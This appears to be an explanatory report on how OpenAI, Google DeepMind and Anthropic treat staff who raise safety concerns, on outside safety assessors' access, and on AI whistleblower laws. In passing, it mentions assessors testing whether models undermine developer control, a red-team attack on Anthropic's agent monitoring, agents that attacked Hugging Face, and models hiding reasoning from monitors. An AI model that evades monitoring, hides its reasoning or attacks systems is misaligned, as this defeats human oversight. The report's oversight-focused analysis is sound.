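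Casar's group could not compel an answer in October. After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticised an internal culture that puts growth ahead of "safety and accountability", ITPro reported. If that case gets far enough, a court could also order OpenAI to produce records about how it treats staff who object.

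### What OpenAI agreed with outside assessors

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outsiders less access. In mid-November the company published its terms for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's.

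Transluce will work unpaid at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, checking how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the complete findings.

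Apollo Research has six people and four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed something broader. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

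The rules about conversations matter most to an employee with a concern. OpenAI decides in advance which of its staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A researcher who thinks her managers skipped a test therefore can't tell Apollo in confidence. Even if she is on the approved list, Apollo may publish what she says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

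Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak had written to Greenblatt on that Slack during the summer. The emergency investigation may have been more open in this respect than the planned assessments that followed, although it was much shorter and its team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

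OpenAI has some answers to these complaints. No law required it to admit the assessors, and it told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list of approved contacts. The list also gives some protection to the employees on it, who know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. OpenAI has thus partly met the researchers' request for clear rules, but mostly by narrowing what is permitted. Other companies withhold some of the same information. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR, for example, also excludes the design of its models.

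Balesni writes that in the week of his dismissal he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed, since Altman had already made a public promise, and "nobody had a good answer."

The assessors won the right to publicly describe the limits on their work, and Apollo appears to have used it early. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

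## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

In the same autumn that OpenAI accused its safety researchers of mishandling information, staff at Google DeepMind in London were protesting against a lifetime contractual ban on criticising Google. They could breach the ban without disclosing any information.

### What the clause forbids

The clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had recently resigned, posted it on X. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he objected that it had no time limit and no exemption for protected disclosures. The Washington Post later reviewed a DeepMind contract with such a ban. That contract's ban continued after employment ended and had no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

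If Kirsch's description is right, a researcher who signs at 28 and leaves at 31 would still be barred from criticising Google at 80, even over a product launched decades after she left. The ban would apply even if her criticism were true and every fact in it came from a newspaper.

The clause binds some of DeepMind's staff in Britain, but the number isn't public. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that many signed it as a condition of employment. About 1,000 people are tied to the London office, according to Fortune (2026), though some may have contracts without the clause. Those who accepted it with a job offer got the job in return, so Google can answer more easily than OpenAI could the objection that staff received nothing new for their silence.

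### How staff found it

Kirsch says he first complained about the clause inside the company, in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October for a different reason, Google's military work.

In April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. But Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto particular uses and little insight into them. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* reports the terms and his criticism.

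Staff had already tried to stop the deal from inside. About 600 employees signed a petition in April against classified military work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety, drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. More junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied to Turner afterwards. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that he learned of the signed contract late one night from a Signal group. He resigned in June.

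Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on routing power through electrical grids, not on any weapons project. She learned of Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government, when Google dismissed American employees who had protested against it in 2024. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she considered not returning from maternity leave, but stayed for another year after a colleague put her in touch with people organising a union at DeepMind, whom she wanted to help. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract and used up her sick leave and holiday.

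Her last day was 20 October. In a farewell letter, which Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* quotes at length, she described feeling pressure at work to deny who she was or keep it private. The next day the BBC published an interview in which she criticised Google and said, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". Kirsch posted his copy of the clause the same day.

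Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same ban. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. Some attacked the clause openly, and others posted an emoji that read "1984". Two of them spoke to the Washington Post, which published its report on 3 November. They asked the newspaper not to name them because they feared what the company might do.

### What Google promised and what it left in place

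On Friday 30 October a Google executive replied in the internal discussion that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, which included "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". The statement did not mention any change to existing staff contracts.

| Who | While working at Google | After leaving |
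|---|---|---|
| Current staff who signed the old clause | The ban applies. | The wording still bans criticism, but Google says it will not enforce it. |
| Former staff who signed the old clause | | The wording still bans criticism, but Google says it will not enforce it. |
| New hires on the updated terms | A ban can still apply. | The new terms contain no ban. |

As the bottom row shows, Google lifted only the restriction on former employees, so a new researcher who wants to criticise the company in public may still have to resign first. Many employers expect that much loyalty from people they are paying, but the new terms don't help someone who sees a danger and wants to warn people while keeping her job.

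Staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. Deletion would give them more lasting protection than a promise not to enforce the clause, because a company can often withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice. English courts can hold a company to the promise when someone has relied on it, so a researcher who left and criticised Google the following week would have a decent defence. But a researcher who plans to leave in five years can't know whether the executive who made the promise will still be there, or whether Google's lawyers will interpret it as he did.

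Suppose a former researcher writes a book about her years at DeepMind, and the publisher's lawyer asks what agreements she has signed. She has to show him a lifetime ban on criticism and press reports of a message on an internal platform she can no longer open. If Google had deleted the clause, she could show him an amendment instead. The lawyer might well decide that the risk is small, but he might also ask her to cut a chapter.

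It is not clear when Google changed its terms for new hires. If it did so before Liguori's interview, it had already decided it could manage without a lifetime ban but still left the ban in older contracts. The change could have been a response to Kirsch's complaint in September. If so, the internal channel worked better than he thought, but only new hires benefited.

### Section 43J and two kinds of criticism

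British law overrides part of the clause. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in any agreement between a worker and an employer is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This applies to separate confidentiality agreements as well as employment contracts, whether or not they mention an exception. The omission that Kirsch complained about therefore gives Google no extra rights, although a reader who doesn't know the Act couldn't tell that from the clause.

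A protected disclosure must convey information. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the failures listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The remaining conditions depend on whom the worker tells.

Suppose a DeepMind researcher says, "In our tests this model told people with chest pains to stay at home, and Google released it anyway." This invented statement fits the Act well because it states facts that point to a danger to health. If she says it to her employer, the law protects her fairly readily. If she says it to a newspaper, she must also reasonably believe that it is substantially true, and she must not be speaking for personal gain. She normally needs a reason for going outside the company, for example that she has already told Google or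 reasonably expects Google to punish her for telling it. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures. If she meets them, the clause is void for that statement, and Google can't use it against her.

Warnings about future AI fit the Act less well. The danger must have already happened, be happening now or be "likely", and British tribunals have sometimes taken that word to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a planned system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may have good reason to warn people, but she could have trouble showing that she thought the catastrophe likely. A general remark that Google is moving too fast might not contain enough information to qualify.

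Liguori, by contrast, told the BBC that Google's push for AI in military operations "makes me feel ashamed to work at Google". Her remark is a moral judgement about contracts that, as far as anyone has established, are lawful. She may reasonably think the public has an interest in hearing it, but it doesn't tend to show any failure on the Act's list, so section 43J leaves the ban in force. A court might still refuse to enforce a lifetime ban on opinions for other reasons, such as freedom of expression, but that defence would be less certain, and she would have to raise it after Google had taken her to court.

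The boundary between the two kinds of statement isn't always clear. Kirsch has argued that current models are "not robust enough" for military use. If he supported that with test results showing that a model confused civilians with soldiers, he would be disclosing a danger to life, and the Act also covers dangers outside Britain. Liguori told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that Google was "complicit in a genocide", which is an allegation of a crime. Israel strongly denies that it is committing genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians, as HR NEWS notes. The Act would cover Liguori's allegation only if she disclosed facts that tended to support it and her belief in them was reasonable.

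The law therefore best protects a researcher who has a specific, documented hazard to report. Kirsch and Liguori, whose resignations exposed the clause, mostly made criticisms that the law protects poorly.

### Why a void term can still deter

Section 43J leaves the full wording of the ban in the contract. How much of it is void depends on facts that a judge would examine only after someone had spoken. An essay by a departing researcher might contain one protected disclosure about a failed test and a dozen opinions about Google's leadership, possibly none of which the Act would protect. To publish safely, she would have to separate the disclosure from the opinions, probably with a lawyer's help, and hope that a court would agree with the division.

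If she got it wrong, the likely penalty would be smaller than the one OpenAI used to threaten, because nobody has reported that DeepMind's clause puts earned equity at risk. Google would also struggle to prove that one former engineer's opinion had cost it money. But it could ask a court to block publication, and even a weak claim would be expensive for an individual to fight.

But a clause can deter only people who know about it, and some of the protesting staff seem to have discovered or rediscovered theirs after Liguori's interview. The fear she described, that "you feel you are being watched", must have had other causes too. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Before October, the clause probably mattered most to people who reread their contracts as they prepared to leave. Everyone else then learned about it from the publicity.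 This may have made the clause more intimidating for a while, which would help explain why the executive answered so quickly.

Kirsch and Liguori both spoke despite the clause, and there are no reports that Google acted against either. This fits Google's claim that it does not enforce the ban. These two cases are little help in estimating how many others the ban has silenced, because people who decide to keep quiet rarely disclose it.

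### What the clause was for

In its reported statements on the clause, Google emphasises its openness to discussion about safety but gives no reason for having banned criticism. The closest it comes is in the dispute over its non-compete agreements, which it defended partly by citing "the sensitive nature of our work", according to it-daily's *Non-compete clauses*. That is a fair reason to stop a researcher from taking unpublished methods to a rival, but, as with OpenAI's ban, it doesn't explain why the company had to forbid criticism as well as disclosure.

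A better defence would be that the public gives insiders too much credit. Spider's Web points out that an employee who criticises her employer may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or disagree with a lawful decision. That could justify asking former staff to be accurate. But libel law already gives Google a remedy against false and damaging claims, and Google can answer its critics from a far larger platform than theirs. Neither an emergency nor the race with OpenAI seems to have prompted the ban, though it is hard to be sure without knowing when Google first used the wording. The ban looks more like a template that favoured the employer and that nobody inside had much reason to question.

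That would also help to explain why the ban lasted. People notice a non-compete as soon as they want to change jobs. When Nando de Freitas publicly told DeepMind staff "don't sign these contracts", as TechRepublic reported, he was complaining about non-competes and notice periods. A ban on criticism affects only those who want to criticise the company, and most people who leave never do. Google apparently never enforced the ban, so no lawsuit drew attention to it. Each employee had signed alone and had no particular reason to ask whether colleagues had signed the same thing.

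After DeepMind employees compared contracts, they got a promise from an executive within ten days of Liguori's interview. They may need more formal collective pressure to get the clause deleted. Earlier in the year, two unions had asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's British staff. A recognised union could ask for one amendment covering everybody. In May, Google told Fortune that the request for recognition was at a very early stage.

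## Anthropic's promise of open dissent and its limits

Anthropic once used the kind of clause that Google DeepMind's staff protested in 2026. It began removing the clause in June 2024. McCandlish, the cofounder who explained the change, said such terms conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic wanted to encourage open dialogue, among other practices, in AI development. According to 10News, former OpenAI researchers founded the company after citing concerns about governance when they left, so its leaders have themselves disagreed with an employer about safety.

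### The severance agreements

McCandlish gave his explanation in the summer of 2024, after outsiders had started asking whether OpenAI was the only company with secret exit terms. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied a ban on criticism to vested equity. He added that anyone who had signed an agreement not to criticize the company could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against people who raised safety concerns.

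Employers usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, who have not yet earned the money. Someone who refused Anthropic's terms might have lost a few months' pay, while Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth at OpenAI. One participant in the discussion had received severance templates for his start-up from an investor and a law firm, and he found a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause in each, so Anthropic may simply have used its lawyers' standard form.

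The agreements, though, were closer to OpenAI's in their secrecy than McCandlish first suggested. He wrote that some had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that his explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence or terms, though he thought McCandlish might not have known this. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered such confidential agreements.

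The release was also partial. Anthropic freed that former employee from his whole clause, but its general promise covered only safety concerns, and it said it would keep honouring mutual agreements. A former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying would have had to decide whether that counted as a safety concern. Anthropic had been changing its templates since 1 June, two weeks after Piper's first article about OpenAI, but told the public only when people pressed it.

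### Commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will test and safeguard its models as they become more capable. The first version, from September 2023, promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Version 2, from October 2024, added that Anthropic would not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and that any non-disparagement clause it did use would let the signer reveal that the clause existed. It also promised to protect people from retaliation if they reported breaches.

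Anthropic's policy is firmer than the assurance Google gave in an internal discussion, because anyone can read Anthropic's, but the company can still revise the policy without asking the people it protects.

In 2024, an Anthropic employee described how the reporting line worked. Staff used an outside company's platform, which they could reach from a private computer and after leaving Anthropic. The platform gave each person a password so they could answer follow-up questions anonymously. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish. Someone who did not trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other participants pointed out the problem with complaining to her about her brother, and the employee said he would suggest adding another director.

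He also said that he would normally just post a concern in a Slack channel, usually one open to the whole company. Anthropic seems to have wanted staff to have both options. Its list of ways to report safety concerns includes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for sharing concerns.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, changed what an employee could report as a breach. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt the training of new models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Under that pledge, a researcher who thought a training run lacked adequate safeguards could report that the company was breaking its own rules. Without it, she may only be able to say that she disagrees with a management decision. Even an anonymous reporting line can be of little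 use to an employee who thinks the rules are too weak. OpenAI's policy leaves a similar gap.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and gambling with people's lives. METR's report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shaken him days earlier, according to Hindustan Times.

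Mills (2026) called him a whistleblower in her *Scoop* headline, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He told her he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its rivals. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." OpenAI's old exit agreements had forbidden this kind of public criticism, which revealed no trade secret.

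Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic after four months, because it starts to vest after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He would have lost it even if he had left quietly. He also still held equity in OpenAI, which he was criticising in the same posts.

It is hard to say how much he gave up. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026). The average is a poor guide to a recent hire's stake, because an estimated 598 employees other than the founders each held more than $100 million. But even a small fraction of $40 million would have been a lot to give up for the sake of two months. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though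 it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research on making models pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon had just called Anthropic irresponsible, and few companies in any industry would be comfortable with a senior employee agreeing in public. Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence of open dissent than any clause in a policy, although a new engineer might not risk saying what a well-known research leader can.

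Mint, citing the Associated Press, quoted Anthropic as saying it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon objected that competition would make such a commitment harder and harder to keep.

### Whether a shared mission makes dissent easier

At Anthropic, it is not strange for an employee to say that AI might kill everyone. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, but that people at Anthropic understood them well. In his account, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish translation, people at Anthropic race anyway because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.

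If he is right, agreement on the mission makes some dissent easier and some harder. A researcher can argue that a model is dangerous, or that a safeguard is weak, and her colleagues will treat it as part of the job. If she argues that Anthropic should stop, they can reply that a less careful company would take the lead. The more dangerous she shows AI to be, the more important it seems that the careful company should win. Evidence about the danger cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the danger and disagree about what competitors would do.

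Dario Amodei has made a version of this argument. In an essay that Fore quotes, he wrote that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Coxon, by contrast, was hopeful about agreements between American companies and thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving models. He also warned that people use exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. An employee could share all of Anthropic's stated aims and still agree with Coxon on that point.

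Hubinger's reply shows that at least one committed employee could endorse a severe criticism without leaving. But Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers across the industry choose their words carefully in the press and voice their fears in private. If so, some of the silence has causes other than contracts. These people may want to sound reasonable, or to avoid embarrassing colleagues whose work they respect.

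A remark attributed to Amodei suggests the same kind of pressure. According to IBTimes UK, he privately called employees who had left "a bunch of rats" and worried that newer recruits had come for the money. The article relies on an unidentified report and includes no reply from the company, so its account deserves some doubt. Even if he said it, he seems to have meant people who left for better offers, not over safety. Still, someone thinking of resigning on principle might wonder whether her colleagues would believe that was her reason. A company that asks people to join for a cause can also treat their leaving as a betrayal more easily than one that offers only pay.

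Amodei does encourage candour towards his competitors, asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. He has said that after several such messages, the other company gets sick of hearing it and sets up a similar team. The same method ought to work on Anthropic, and Coxon's posts were in effect such a message.

A long-serving employee whose shares are now worth tens of millions of dollars can easily live without a salary, so she can resign in protest more comfortably than most people. But the shares also give her a reason not to lower their price. If a public warning reduced it by 1%, an employee with a $40 million stake would lose $400,000 on paper, and so would a colleague with the same stake who had said nothing. Knowing this could make her feel awkward around her colleagues, even if no manager threatened her.

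### Leaked messages and a private bill

Internal Anthropic messages reached The New York Times in June 2026, during the company's dispute with the US government. Any company whose staff argue in writing, in channels that many colleagues can read, runs this risk. It can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to each channel. Anthropic already had some private channels for compartmentalised work in 2024, according to the employee who described the reporting line.

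Later in 2026, another leak revealed that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill. In Wiblin's reading, the bill would have made it very hard for any government to halt a dangerous AI project. He criticized both the bill and the way Anthropic had promoted it, which he said made it hard for insiders or outsiders to object.

Lobbyists often keep early drafts private because the text is likely to change and opponents will attack its worst sentence. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a draft private for a few weeks, though it is unrelated to preventing theft. But this draft concerned who would be able to stop Anthropic, and the company's safety staff might be expected to have strong views on that.

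Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but called the problem one of communication. Anthropic also said it would rewrite the part on state laws, though according to Wiblin the proposed changes would still not let states halt the training or release of a model. Wiblin urged staff to speak up and thought continued pressure would probably move the policy team. Employees who had known about the draft earlier could have applied that pressure before outsiders did. The visible concession came after publicity, as with the exit terms at OpenAI and the lifetime ban at Google.

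### What METR may see and what it may not

In October 2026 Anthropic put in writing the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator. It gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures (the internal designs of its models). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes these terms.

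METR can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic having a veto. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was removed. Readers would at least know that METR thought a redaction went too far, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact carefully.

The company is planning three levels of access for outside evaluators:

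| Level | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

These terms were harder to negotiate than Amodei's public statements suggested. In September he had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled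 their own conclusions, and that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. By 8 October one of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

The METR agreement is much easier to apply than xAI's ban on revealing anything a competitor could use. A researcher who believes that Anthropic skipped a safety test can tell METR, because that fact is not customer data, legal advice or model architecture. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. She would not be leaking, and she would not first need to be on a list of approved contacts, as an OpenAI employee would before speaking freely to Apollo Research. METR could then investigate and publish its findings.

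She might still hesitate, because METR's staff work on Anthropic's laptops and her employer can probably read anything she writes to them through the company's systems. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written right to such interviews would protect her better than general encouragement to share.

An earlier arrangement shows how much the wording matters. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which the company let three outside groups, including METR, study roughly 250,000 conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic limited its right of review to users' privacy, information that could help people misuse the models, research accuracy and its own confidential information. The last category is so broad that a company could use it to cover almost any awkward internal fact. A narrower category,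 such as model architecture, would be harder to apply to a skipped test.

METR also restricts what its staff can say publicly. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells them to base comments on AI companies only on public information. They may make specific points, such as noting that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but sweeping judgements belong in official statements. So six people may see a great deal at Anthropic, but the public will hear about it only through METR as an organisation. Companies would be unlikely to admit evaluators who talked freely about what they had seen, and METR has worked inside OpenAI too. But an individual evaluator who thinks METR is being too gentle with Anthropic is in much the same position as a worried employee.

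Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't choose a different regulator because it dislikes the findings. But Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR has the advantage that it can publish, while bank examiners mostly report to their agency in confidence. It also has some record of reporting unwelcome results. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR announced that the attacks had revealed several new vulnerabilities.

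The exclusion of architectures is the most debatable part of the line. Anthropic's reason is that such information has a high risk of leaking, and a competitor would want a design. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Keeping designs away from an organisation that works with several rivals is a sensible precaution.

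Yet a model's design can also determine whether people can supervise it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had warned OpenAI about architectures that would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR can read the reasoning that Anthropic's models write down and test whether the monitoring catches bad behaviour, but without seeing the design, it may not be able to tell how much reasoning goes unwritten. Anthropic could keep the design secret and still let METR verify this, perhaps by having one cleared person inspect the design and publish only the answer.

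## Whistleblower laws for AI developers

AI companies can revise or withdraw their promises to staff, but a whistleblower statute binds them whether or not they agree, and it can override a contract an employee has already signed. Most US whistleblower statutes are general laws that protect people who report lawbreaking. California went further with SB 53, which has protected some staff of AI developers since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

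### California's SB 53

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A red-teamer should qualify, but a billing engineer who happens to see an alarming test result probably doesn't. The definition does not mention contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

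A covered employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

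SB 53 also protects employees who report that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. This protection has no catastrophic-risk threshold, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only above one. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If it commits in the framework to red-teaming before every launch, skipping it breaks state law, and an employee can report that without estimating how many people might die. However, the company writes the framework and can weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, which leaves its staff with less to report.

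She may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents such a report. A clause like xAI's therefore can't stop her from telling the Attorney General about a skipped test, though it can stop her from telling a newspaper.

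SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. In 2024, Anthropic's staff discussed how awkward it was to complain to Daniela Amodei about her brother, Dario. Under SB 53, the company would not have to share such a report with him, but it would have to share it with her unless she was accused too.

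An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover her legal fees if she wins, and ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant the order. An appeal does not suspend it.

Staff outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor. The billing engineer could therefore use it to report that the company broke its framework, but not to report a danger that breaks no law.

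### The European Directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It applies only to breaches in listed areas of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. For about eight months, people who reported a breach of the AI Act there lacked the Directive's full protection, unless the facts also fell under an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety. The channel accepts anonymous reports and lets the Office ask the sender follow-up questions without learning their identity.

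A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. A breach can include conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, so skipping red-teaming may well be a breach. The whistleblower doesn't have to tell the company first, and no contract can waive her rights. If she reasonably believed she had to reveal a trade secret to expose the breach, the company cannot hold her liable for revealing it.

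The Directive works through national laws, which can go further. Ireland's law, for example, also covers dangers to health and safety that are not illegal. A researcher in San Francisco could also send a report to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to enforce European protections if she were dismissed in California.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025. The bill would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff (U.S. Senate, 2025).

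S. 1792 would protect two kinds of report, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An "AI security vulnerability" is a weakness that could let someone steal or acquire AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security was about this kind of weakness. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists regulators, the Justice Department, Congress and the employer as permitted recipients.

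The bill would bar employers from dismissing, threatening or blacklisting someone for such a report, or discriminating against them in the terms of their "employment or post-employment", according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. That phrase might cover a company that excluded a critic from share sales after she left, though a court would have to decide. A worker who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using clauses signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did.

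Congress has moved slowly on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But a procedural vote on the defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July, and the Senate had not begun debating it by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, and there are no reports of a vote since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

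### Other states and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates frontier developers in much the same way as SB 53 but seems to leave protecting staff to the state's fairly strong general labour law. That law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They normally have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body.

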